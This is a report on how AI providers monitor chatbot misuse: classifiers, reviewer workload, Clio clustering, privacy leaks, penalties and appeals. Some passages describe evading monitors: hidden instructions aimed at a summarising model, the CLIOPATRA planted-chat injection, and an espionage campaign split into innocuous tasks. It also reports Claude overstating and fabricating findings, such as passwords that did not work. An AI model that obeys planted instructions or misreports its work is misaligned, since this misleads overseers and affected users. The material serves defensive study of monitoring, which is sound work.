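The probe's higher rate of false alarms on harmless security questions was partly deliberate. When choosing its threshold, the researchers gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because real attacks are rare, and 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a harmless security question. This keeps the total number of false alarms down, but a student asking how a famous data breach worked is about ten times as likely to set off the probe as a programmer asking for help with a web page.

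A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of the attack requests in very long prompts, because a single harmful passage barely changes an average over several hundred thousand tokens. The probe in the table instead averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average.

Gradual conversations remained difficult, and the test would not have covered a scheme spread over several separate conversations. Neither company measured what happens when flags go to people. Human review is in effect another stage, far more expensive than any of the others.

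### Precision, recall and the number of reviewers

Recall is the share of real cases that a system flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. If real cases are rare enough, almost every flag will be wrong, even with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

Suppose a hypothetical service has 100 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000, or 1,000 in total, are serious. A classifier with 90 per cent recall flags 900 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it also flags about 100,000 harmless conversations, so its precision is about 0.9 per cent. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case for six hours a day can review 72 cases, so the service needs about 1,400 reviewers on duty every day to review every flagged conversation.

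Now suppose the service adds a costlier check that keeps 90 per cent of the real flags and only 1 per cent of the false ones:

| | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Serious conversations flagged | 900 | 810 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | about 0.9% | about 45% |
| Overall recall | 90% | 81% |
| Reviewers needed each day | about 1,400 | about 25 |

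The extra check keeps about 99,000 innocent conversations a day out of human review, but it also discards 90 serious ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of harm. A team might accept it for spam but not for planned shootings, where it could let more flags through and hire more reviewers.

The result depends heavily on the second check dismissing 99 per cent of the false flags. Those conversations have already fooled one classifier and may well fool another that learned from similar examples. If the check let 10 per cent through instead of 1, precision would drop to 7.5 per cent and the service would need 150 reviewers. Combining different kinds of check therefore helps. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of their probe and a separate classifier than between the scores of two separate classifiers. This would explain why adding the probe improved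 detection more than adding a second classifier of the same kind.

The invented false-positive rate is also fairly optimistic for some subjects. Kramár and colleagues' probe flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding requests. If a service flagged harmless conversations at that rate, a single check would produce about 700,000 false flags a day. Five minutes per case is optimistic too, since the reviewer in the rifle example had to read three weeks of messages. At half an hour each, even the 1,810 cases left after two checks would take about 150 reviewers.

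### How common is distress?

Signs of serious distress are much more common than the invented rate of 1 in 100,000. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that each week, about 0.15 per cent of users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts these groups at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

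To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote guides to the signs that distinguish sensitive conversations, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and measured how often the signs appeared in real traffic. It calls the results an initial analysis and says they may change materially as its methods improve. The categories overlap, so adding the two numbers would count some people twice. OpenAI gives no margin of error, which could be large because the signs are so rare. If it wrongly counted 0.07 per cent of unaffected users as showing signs of psychosis or mania, that error alone would produce an estimate as high as the published one.

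The same post reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They were judging whether the model's responses were desirable, not whether users were in danger, so the figure doesn't measure how accurate the estimates of distress are. But it suggests that even specialists with time to think often disagree about these conversations.

Suppose a person had to review one conversation a week for each of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each reviewer handled 72 cases a day, this would take about 2,400 reviewers on duty every day, even with no false alarms from the software. Doing the same for the 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania would take about 1,100 more, or fewer if some users are in both groups.

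Better classifiers wouldn't solve this. If the invented single check looked once at each user's week, about 57 per cent of its flags for suicidal planning or intent would be correct, because these signs are much more common than those in the earlier example. Even without the false flags, the queue would be enormous. A provider has to decide which of these users a reviewer could help more than the model's own answer, a crisis line or a different model could.

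OpenAI has people review a narrow group of conversations. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate someone the company may notify if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. Automated monitoring flags a conversation, and a small team of specially trained people reviews it before OpenAI notifies anyone. OpenAI doesn't give the team's size. Fifty people on duty each day could review about 25,000 cases a week at the same pace, or roughly 2 per cent of the 1.2 million, so the software would have to dismiss or handle nearly all the others.

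### Which flag comes first?

A queue sorted by classifier score puts the flags most likely to be correct at the top, but not necessarily the most serious ones. For example, a classifier might assign a 95 per cent chance that one account is sending spam and a 5 per cent chance that another user is planning to attack someone tonight. A reviewer should see the possible attack first. A sensible ranking multiplies the chance that a flag is correct by the harm that would follow if it were, and also accounts for how soon the harm could happen.

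The most severe cases may not be the most urgent. Someone who has spent months trying to make a biological weapon may be more dangerous than someone who threatens to hit his neighbour after work, but the threat to the neighbour needs to be reviewed the same day. Teams can give each kind of case its own deadline or queue. OpenAI aims to review Trusted Contact cases in under an hour. It reserves deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the overall risk, for a limited number of cases with signs of potentially serious harm.

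Deadlines also require spare capacity. In the invented service with two checks, 1,810 cases a day is about 75 an hour. Its 25 reviewers each work six hours a day, so about six are on duty at any moment and can clear about 75 cases an hour. They would keep up only if cases arrived at a steady rate. A busy evening would create a backlog that they couldn't clear until traffic dropped, so the service would need more than 25 reviewers to meet a one-hour target.

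Reviewers may never open low-ranked cases if new, more serious ones keep arriving. The team could raise a case's priority as it waits, or have reviewers read a few low-ranked cases at random. Otherwise, the team would never find out if the ranking was wrong.

### Looking for missed cases

Reviewers confirm or reject each flag, so their decisions give a team a running estimate of precision, the share of flags that are correct. They can't be used to estimate recall, the share of serious cases that the software flags, because the cases it missed never reached the queue. To estimate how many it missed, a team has to examine some of the unflagged conversations.

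Having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations is the obvious method, but it hardly works for rare harms. In the invented service, the cheap check misses 100 serious conversations among almost 100 million, so a reviewer would have to read about a million to find one. Finding none in a smaller sample is weak evidence that few were missed. If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and found no serious cases, the team could say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 was serious, which is compatible with almost 100,000 missed cases a day.

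It is much more efficient to sample the conversations that the lighter check flagged and the more intensive check dismissed. Of these roughly 99,000 conversations, 90 are serious cases, or about one in 1,100. A team could read many of these and relatively few from the rest of the traffic, then weight the results to estimate the total. However, the team would learn little about conversations that none of its classifiers flagged.

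Software can examine a much larger random sample than people can. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a pilot that used de-identified conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to an earlier model. OpenAI had the new model rewrite the final response in each conversation, then labelled the responses automatically. It estimated that 99.9534 per cent of the new model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million. The pilot did not estimate how many dangerous users the classifiers had missed, but a team could use the same kind of sampling to look for them.

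OpenAI lists several weaknesses in the method, including changes in traffic over time and the difficulty of recreating the original context. Automatic labelling also brings back false alarms. On a random million conversations from the invented service, a labeller with the same error rates as the cheap check would find nine of the ten serious ones and wrongly mark about 1,000 others. If the team published this count unchecked, it would overstate the number of serious conversations about a hundredfold. Reviewers could read the marked conversations in about 14 working days between them, then look up how many of the nine the usual checks had flagged. The labeller should work differently from those checks, or it will tend to miss the same cases.

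Human review reduces users' privacy. Reviewers have some reason to suspect a problem when they open a flagged conversation, but not when they open one chosen at random, and nearly everyone whose messages they read in a random sample will be innocent. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT notifies users of that feature when it flags a conversation for human review. Giving similar notice to people in a random sample would be more honest than saying nothing, but it could frighten people who had done nothing to attract attention.

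De-identification reduces the intrusion by removing names and other details that point to a person. It works less well for long, personal conversations. The man who spent three weeks writing about a judge and a custody case might be recognisable to anyone in his town, even without his name. De-identification also creates a problem when a reviewer comes across someone who seems to be in immediate danger, because the reviewer can't help unless the provider has kept a way to trace the conversation back to an account. Keeping one makes the people in the sample less anonymous than the word "de-identified" implies.

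## How can misuse be found across many conversations?

A reviewer who read every conversation separately would still miss some misuse. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The request looks the same either way, and only the pattern of clicks over time shows the difference.

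People can also spread a scheme over many accounts, or divide a job into parts that each look harmless. And some abuse is so new that nobody has built a classifier for it.

Most of the public evidence on finding patterns of misuse across conversations comes from Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have built comparable tools, but *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of attacks on such tools, found that only Anthropic's Clio was documented well enough to test.

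### How Clio groups conversations

Clio starts with a sample of conversations and extracts attributes, called facets, from each one, such as the language, the number of turns or the user's request. Ordinary code can count the turns. A small model writes a short summary of the request, with instructions to leave out private information. In Anthropic's example, taken from a public collection of conversations called WildChat, a user wanted a caption for a video about marketing for small businesses. The summary kept little beyond the request and its subject.

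Software then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre point, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Because the grouping depends on meaning, it can bring together accounts whose users reword their requests to avoid a search for matching text.

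Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group, along with some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a short description. The caption request went into a group titled "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". Another model then rates each description for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation.

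A large sample can produce thousands of groups of conversations, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. For example, captions sit under social media content, which sits under digital marketing. Analysts can start with a few dozen broad headings and work down to narrower groups, or colour a map of the groups by language, growth or classifier score.

Anthropic estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations. A reviewer reading 72 a day, the pace assumed earlier, would need about 1,400 working days to read them all.

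### How accurate the groups are

Anthropic staff compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. The inaccurate ones usually left out some topics from a long conversation, though they tended to keep the more harmful ones. Staff also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that, on average, 3 per cent of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there.

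To test the whole process, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on known topics. Clio sorted them into 20 categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84 per cent. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Claude tended to avoid writing convincing examples and partly because some of the harmful topics overlapped. Both explanations are plausible, but Clio's accuracy remains least certain on harmful conversations, which matter most to trust and safety teams.

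These tests covered only what conversations were about. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that the results don't carry over to questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt. If an analyst asks Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them. The instructions for describing groups also favour naming harm clearly, so a label can sound worse than the typical conversation in the group. For example, a correct answer given without caveats might be labelled "overconfidence".

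Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. An alarming label is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't proof of what the people in the group did.

### What Anthropic found with it

Clio exposed several coordinated schemes, including the spam network that Anthropic removed in 2024. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic bans such content but generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were working together.

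Clio also helped staff find several accounts used to resell access to Claude. Such an account may contain conversations from many unrelated people, so a reviewer who assumes they all came from one person could badly misjudge it.

For the search before the 2024 US election, Claude picked out conversations about American politics and voting, and Clio grouped them. Some groups were harmless, such as those about how the political system works, while others led to further Clio runs and limited human review. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules prohibited, such as writing campaign material.

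That is only partly reassuring about large disinformation campaigns, because Anthropic cautions that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent. Anthropic also says Clio is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because one conversation doesn't form a pattern.

To find mistakes in its classifiers, Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was in a random sample of 500,000. It then compared the average rating in each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. In a group about choosing profile pictures, the classifiers flagged far more than the ratings justified. They flagged 60 per cent of the conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, but only 31 per cent in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

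This is a practical way to look for missed cases, since staff can go straight to the groups where the two measures disagree instead of reading conversations at random. The method depends on Claude's ratings being right. In a check on 200 conversations, those ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with staff rankings.

### When a group leads back to an account

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, analysts see descriptions and counts but can't open the conversations. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the privacy check, because they could hide a small ring of accounts that break the rules. It also keeps each result linked to its account, and only a few authorised staff can see these results. Safety runs also include some traffic from Anthropic's API, but both kinds of run exclude trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements.

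When a group of conversations looks suspicious, designated staff review flagged ones in a secure environment before they act. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically just because a conversation falls in such a group. That is sensible, because about 30 conversations in a group of 1,000 might not belong there, and some of those could come from people who had done nothing wrong.

Research can still prompt an investigation. In spring 2026, research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) each used Clio to study about 250,000 conversations. Some of the resulting clusters of conversations described violations of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic says it passes such findings to its Safeguards team in aggregated form. The team would learn what people were doing, but would presumably have to run its own search to identify them.

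### Summarising one account's activity

Clio is suited to finding patterns across many users. Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation to look more closely at one user, and used it to monitor Claude's computer use tool after the launch in October 2024.

A model first summarises each interaction, reducing what may be hundreds of thousands of tokens, including screenshots, to a few hundred. Each summary records what the user seemed to want, what happened in the real world, and metadata such as the language. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so the model can then write a usage summary, usually covering one user. The usage summary describes the kinds of activity, cites representative interactions, analyses possible harms and assigns a severity level, which determines whether a person should review the account.

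The reviewer reads the usage summary first. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and then a random sample of the others. For a suspected click farm, the cited interactions might show repeated clicks on the same adverts, but the random sample might show that the account belongs to a company testing its own website. Without the random sample, the reviewer would see only the interactions the model selected to support its conclusion.

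This procedure offers less protection against a summary that makes abuse look innocent, because the reviewer would have no reason to open the record. Someone could try to cause this by hiding instructions to the summarising model in their prompts. Sumers and colleagues withhold the model's exact instructions to make such attacks harder.

Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated 96 per cent of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98 per cent complete enough. Usage summaries are harder to test because they contain broader inferences. Anthropic measured their precision and recall against reviewers' decisions and found the summaries "highly reliable", but published no figures.

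The method's designers gave the model a description of likely harms and told it to flag anything else that was overtly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which they hadn't listed. Apart from known testers' activity, the most harmful behaviour Anthropic had seen by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, but agents were much less capable then.

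Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the conversations. This is the right choice because a summary of months of someone's activity can reveal more than any single message.

### An attack divided into ordinary tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

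The attackers' software divided the work into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and people who defend networks do the same things every day. The harm was clear only from the sequence of tasks and the fact that the targets hadn't agreed to them.

Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection, but does not say which signal came first. Its investigators found that at peak times the accounts had sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could send them by hand. Claude also received large amounts of data and produced comparatively little text. Anthropic took this as evidence that Claude was analysing stolen data rather than explaining things to a human reader. It estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical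 work.

A provider can monitor metadata, such as request rates and the sizes of inputs and outputs, without anyone reading a conversation. This metadata could help a team choose which accounts to examine, but it wouldn't be enough for a ban, because a legitimate company that runs coding agents all night could produce similar numbers.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate, and worked with the authorities while it mapped the rest of the operation. Banning each account as soon as it is found limits the damage, but it can also warn the people behind it that they have been detected.

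Anthropic doesn't explain how it linked the accounts, and it has good reason not to, since the next group could use the explanation to avoid detection. But without it, outsiders can't judge how certain the links were or whether Anthropic missed some of the group's accounts. With a 30-day retention period, investigators would also see only the last month of a longer campaign.

The investigators also couldn't accept Claude's account of the attack without checking it. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A team that relied on those claims might have told organisations about break-ins that never happened.

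Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the investigation. The company then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and started developing new techniques for investigating operations spread over many accounts. It also began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Earlier detection would have mattered in this case because some of the intrusions succeeded before the company stopped them.

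### Can someone extract private details from the summaries?

Anthropic publishes some of Clio's results, so the descriptions need to protect the people whose conversations they summarise. To test this, Anthropic had a model look for private information at each stage of a run on 5,000 conversations. About 10 per cent of the original conversations could identify a person or a specific group. The share fell to about 1.5 per cent in the summaries, and the model found no such information in the final descriptions. On a separate set of 1,237 examples, the model distinguished private from harmless descriptions 98 per cent of the time.

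That test used ordinary conversations, which nobody had written to defeat Clio. Annamalai and colleagues tested what a determined attacker could do, using their own copy of Clio with made-up medical conversations. The attacker knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wants to learn their illness. The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's, so that Clio groups them together and the group is large enough to keep. The planted chats also contain instructions intended to make the summarising model repeat the target's details in the group's description.

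The researchers tried this on 100 targets, each mixed with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. Without Clio, a model guessed the right illness 22 per cent of the time. When Clio ran on Claude models, a simple text search of its descriptions raised this to 34 per cent, and having another model interpret them raised it to 39 per cent. The descriptions named an illness for 17 of the 100 targets, and an attacker who answered only in those cases was right every time. The study's headline figure of 65 per cent comes from Qwen models, for which Anthropic hadn't designed Clio's prompts.

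When the researchers ran Clio's privacy check on 163 descriptions from which they had extracted an illness, it rated none of them unacceptable. More than half got the top score, on the grounds that they contained no names and only common symptoms. The check evaluates each description alone and doesn't account for an attacker combining it with what they already know about someone.

The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, it extracted the illness of only 2 per cent of targets when Clio ran on Claude. If the researchers again used 100 targets, it succeeded on two people. That would be a serious breach for both, but two cases are too few to show that such an attacker would always be right.

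In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic judged that outsiders could plant conversations, but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant them. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in a random sample and get past human reviewers.

Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the groups it was about to publish. Anthropic reports that the team couldn't identify anyone, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, the company plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit doesn't rule out their attack, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance.

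Random sampling seems to be Anthropic's best defence. Suppose a study samples one conversation in 400 and keeps only groups of at least 50. An attacker would have to plant about 20,000 chats for 49 of them to enter the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included. To expect to reach one person, the attacker would have to target 400 people and plant about 8 million chats. Annamalai and colleagues, citing Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, point out that malicious actors reportedly send conversations on that scale already. But sending that many to learn one stranger's diagnosis would be expensive, and a provider ought to notice 8 million similar chats.

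Clio's safeguards therefore look adequate against someone who only reads the published descriptions, but they are weaker against an attacker who can influence its input. Anthropic can't guarantee a limit on how much such an attacker could learn.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy does set a limit. It requires that adding or removing one record should barely change the likelihood of any result. Formally, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs:

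Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including someone's conversation can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ (delta). This is true no matter what the attacker already knows or how many other conversations they plant.

Anthropic decided that formal privacy guarantees were difficult to apply to Clio's detailed written descriptions. *Urania* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, tries to provide them. According to *SHIP* (2026), which compares several private methods of analysis, Urania first uses a model to extract a summary and keywords from each conversation. It then groups the conversations with a differentially private algorithm, counts the keywords in each group, and adds random noise to the counts before choosing the most common keywords. It generates the descriptions from those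 keywords. A word that appears in only one person's chat is unlikely to stand out from the noise.

Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania they had deliberately made vulnerable by using the list of possible illnesses as its keywords. With Claude models and ε set to 25, the attacker's answers were right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent against Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated illness into a description, so the attacker could no longer rely on the descriptions. With ε at 50, accuracy rose to 65 per cent, and with Qwen models it returned to 100 per cent.

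These settings are far too weak to provide a meaningful guarantee. At an ε of 25, one conversation could make a result 72 billion times as likely. The noise worked fairly well against this attack, but there is no mathematical guarantee that it would work against a better one. Urania's guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, so someone who discusses an illness in 20 chats has less protection than someone who mentions it once.

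Stronger privacy settings need more noise, which makes the results less useful. Annamalai and colleagues report that Urania is substantially less useful even at weak settings, partly because it covers fewer topics. But when Google applied Urania to requests for its Nano Banana image generator, evaluators preferred Urania's descriptions to ones made without differential privacy, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026). Both findings can be true, because someone comparing two descriptions of a group can't see which other groups are missing.

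Fixed categories also reduce leaks. In a study of ChatGPT use, OpenAI had classifiers assign conversations to predefined labels and published only results that combined at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues think this makes open-ended leaks unlikely, although rare combinations of labels could still identify someone. But predefined labels won't include kinds of abuse that nobody has thought of.

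Missing topics do little harm in a public report on chatbot use, but they are a much bigger problem for a trust and safety team because new abuse often begins with a few accounts. Differential privacy is designed to hide the influence of any one conversation, including one in which somebody plans an attack. To find that person, a team needs results it can trace to an account, and the user's privacy then depends on who else can see those results.

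## What does a reviewer do with a flagged case?

A reviewer can dismiss a flagged case, find a violation or escalate it, and each decision calls for different details. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and has them work in secure systems under confidentiality rules, but it doesn't specify which details they see.

### What has to be visible at each stage

To dismiss a flag, a reviewer needs the flagged message, the conversation around it, the model's replies and the category of harm that the classifier was meant to detect. The user's name, email address and payment details don't help with that decision, so the system can replace them with a code.

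Deciding whether to show reviewers older conversations is harder. A provider could keep them closed unless the current conversation looked suspicious, so that many innocent people would not have their history read. But the reviewer in the rifle example would then have dismissed the flag, because the conversation about a sticking bolt looked ordinary. A good compromise would be to show the reviewer a list of earlier flags, refusals and warnings. The reviewer would then see the two refusals and the warning, and could open those conversations and leave the rest closed.

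To find a violation, the reviewer has to compare the user's exact words with the rule and check where the words came from. The user may have pasted in someone else's text to translate it, or an intruder may have written the message. OpenAI handles suspected break-ins separately from safety suspensions and tells affected users to change their passwords. So before banning anyone, a reviewer should know whether someone signed in from an unfamiliar device shortly before the violation. Security staff could tell the reviewer this without revealing where the user lives.

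OpenAI doesn't explain how it finds a banned user's other accounts. Finding them would require identifiers such as phone numbers, payment cards and devices, but usually wouldn't require reading conversations. A shared card or laptop is weak evidence because a whole family may use it, and the ban could affect a sibling who had done nothing wrong.

After an escalation, mental health and behavioural experts help OpenAI assess difficult cases. OpenAI keeps its criteria for contacting the police flexible because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack in a conversation. In the rifle example, the new conversation mentioned a gun and a deadline, but the possible target appeared only in older ones. An investigator would have to read both the new conversation and those older ones, but could leave the man's conversations about his tax return unopened. If a referral became likely,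 the investigator would also need his name and location.

### From a warning to a ban

OpenAI said in a 2024 report on its content moderation that its response depends on the service, the rule, the severity of the violation and the user's track record. In ChatGPT, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the model's response, and bans accounts only for egregious behaviour. It doesn't publish a standard of proof for each response. A sensible standard would require more evidence for the responses that are harder to undo:

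| Response | Effect on the user | Evidence it should require |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The account stays open | A message that probably breaks a rule |
| Ended conversation | The user has to start a new chat | A strong signal in that conversation, which a classifier can supply |
| Restricted feature, such as link sharing | The user can't pass the chat to others | Content that would be harmful if it spread, whatever the user intended |
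| Temporary suspension | The user loses access for a set time | One serious violation, or further violations after a warning |
| Permanent closure | The user loses the account | A person's reading of the content and relevant history, with a check that the account holder wrote it |
| Search for other accounts | The user may lose those too | A confirmed ban, and several signs that the same person controls the accounts |

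OpenAI says that continued violations after a warning may lead to permanent account closure, so a mistaken warning can make the next penalty harsher. This is a good reason to let people challenge warnings, as OpenAI does.

Restricting sharing is useful when the content is harmful but the user's purpose is unclear. If someone writes a fake news report about a bombing, disabling the share link stops the report from spreading through it. The reviewer doesn't have to decide whether the user is a novelist or a hoaxer, and a novelist would lose very little.

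### How OpenAI handles requests for child sexual abuse material

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a series of penalties for people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material. The 2024 report gave uploading such material as an example of a violation that leads OpenAI to terminate an account. The new penalties apply to attempts to find or generate it and begin with a warning.

The warning explains that sexualising children causes harm even if the requested material is artificial, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026). It also offers specialist support for people who want to stop. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity that advised OpenAI, says its Stop It Now helpline already gets frequent calls from people referred by an AI chatbot. That suggests some users follow the advice, though it doesn't show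 how many change their behaviour.

Signed-in users can't reopen a conversation after ChatGPT stops it. If OpenAI also suspends the account, it emails the user the reason, the length of the suspension and any available next steps. Clicking to acknowledge the warning doesn't restore access. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a 24-hour pause, but Business Today notes that the company's help page specifies no standard 24-hour period and mentions suspension only "in some cases".

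Accounts of the measures also differ on what happens to the conversation. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI will remove it, while the help page says it is hidden from the user's history. Either way, the user has to write an appeal from memory, and the appeal would be of little use unless OpenAI kept a copy of the conversation to re-examine.

Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, permanent account closure or a report to the authorities. Users can appeal a temporary suspension, but they stay locked out until the appeal succeeds or the suspension ends. For a 24-hour suspension, the main benefit of a successful appeal may be a clean record, if OpenAI also removes the violation from the user's history.

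The measures apply to personal accounts in ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes, on the web and on mobile. People who use ChatGPT without signing in may also see the warnings, but they have no account to suspend. The measures don't yet cover Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, voice mode, the coding agent Codex or the desktop apps, although OpenAI's ban on such material still applies there. If a person mostly used voice mode, a reviewer shouldn't treat the lack of earlier warnings on their account as a sign of good behaviour.

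Some people who write about child sexual abuse are victims describing what happened to them. A warning about harmful behaviour, followed by a suspension, would be a terrible response to a child asking for help. A classifier could give high scores to both victims' disclosures and abusive requests, so a reviewer would need to read the conversation to correct such a mistake. Kumari reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commissioned guidance for developers on how AI systems should respond to these disclosures.

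When a flagged case includes an uploaded file, the reviewer also needs the request to understand what the user was trying to do. OpenAI has seen users upload abusive images and ask the model to describe them in detail or use them in fictional role-play. If the file matches a known abusive image, the reviewer can usually read only the text, without opening the file.

New images are more likely to need human review. In early tests of OpenAI's new image classifier by outside companies, reviewers at one of them, fal, confirmed 72 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. The other 28 per cent could have included known abuse material or images the reviewers couldn't classify, but a company that banned every user with a high-confidence flag could still have punished many people wrongly. Another company, invideo AI, said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. According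 to UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, OpenAI stresses that people must still review the results, and it won't give the tool to individual developers without training in this kind of review.

### What happens in an appeal

OpenAI tells users to check their notification for the reason for a penalty and to appeal through the link in it. Each decision has its own link, so someone who has received both a suspension and another penalty must use the link for the decision they want to appeal. Users who can't open the email about a warning or closure can fill in a form. For these appeals, OpenAI asks for relevant information about the account's activity, the dates of any suspected unauthorised access and why the user thinks the decision was wrong.

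A user can't answer an accusation they don't understand. If the notice gives only the label "cyber abuse", an honest user may have no idea which of several hundred conversations caused it. Quoting the offending message would help, but it would also show a criminal what the classifier detects. A date and a general description of the problem would usually be a fair compromise.

OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". It doesn't say whether a different person reviews the appeal, or whether that person can see the first reviewer's reasoning. Ideally, the second reviewer would decide before reading the first decision, because it's easy to agree with a colleague who sounds confident. They should also get more context than the first reviewer had, including the user's explanation.

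Some users doubt that anyone reads their appeals. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user says they recruit cybersecurity staff and pasted candidates' CVs into ChatGPT. The CVs listed "penetration testing" and "exploit development" as past jobs. OpenAI closed the account and rejected the appeal in a standard message, which the recruiter took as evidence that no person had read the appeal.

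That conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can read an appeal and then send a standard reply. The story is also unverified, though a classifier could plausibly react to those words, since Anthropic's classifiers made a similar mistake with job seekers' CVs. If the recruiter's account is accurate, someone who read the conversation alongside the explanation should have been able to see the error.

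Other mistakes affect many people at once. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, another unverified forum post, a student says that OpenAI closed their account on 5 June 2026, when a system fault affected other users too. The student says many of those users received an email admitting the mistake and got their accounts back. A provider that discovers such a fault should search for everyone it affected and restore their accounts without waiting for appeals.

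Staff can also learn from a successful appeal what went wrong. If a classifier mistook a CV for a request to attack a computer, engineers can add the example to its training data or raise its threshold. If the classifier applied the rule correctly but the rule was too broad, the policy needs to change. The reviewer may also have misread the conversation and need more training or clearer guidance. Sometimes the AI model is at fault, for instance when a user asks an ordinary question and the model steers the conversation towards prohibited material. Staff would then need to pass the case to the people who train the model. If the database records only "appeal upheld", staff can't use it to tell these cases apart.

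Appeals give a poor estimate of how often a team makes mistakes, because many people don't appeal. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. If half of those 50 appeal and the second reviewer spots 80 per cent of the errors, the provider restores 20 accounts. Its apparent error rate is 2 per cent, although the real one is 5 per cent. People who need the account for work might appeal more often than people who are ashamed of the accusation. The team could get a better estimate by having a second reviewer re-examine a random sample of all bans.

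### Flags that lead to nothing

Nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag, or when a flag never reaches a reviewer. Teams may discover these mistakes only after someone has been hurt.

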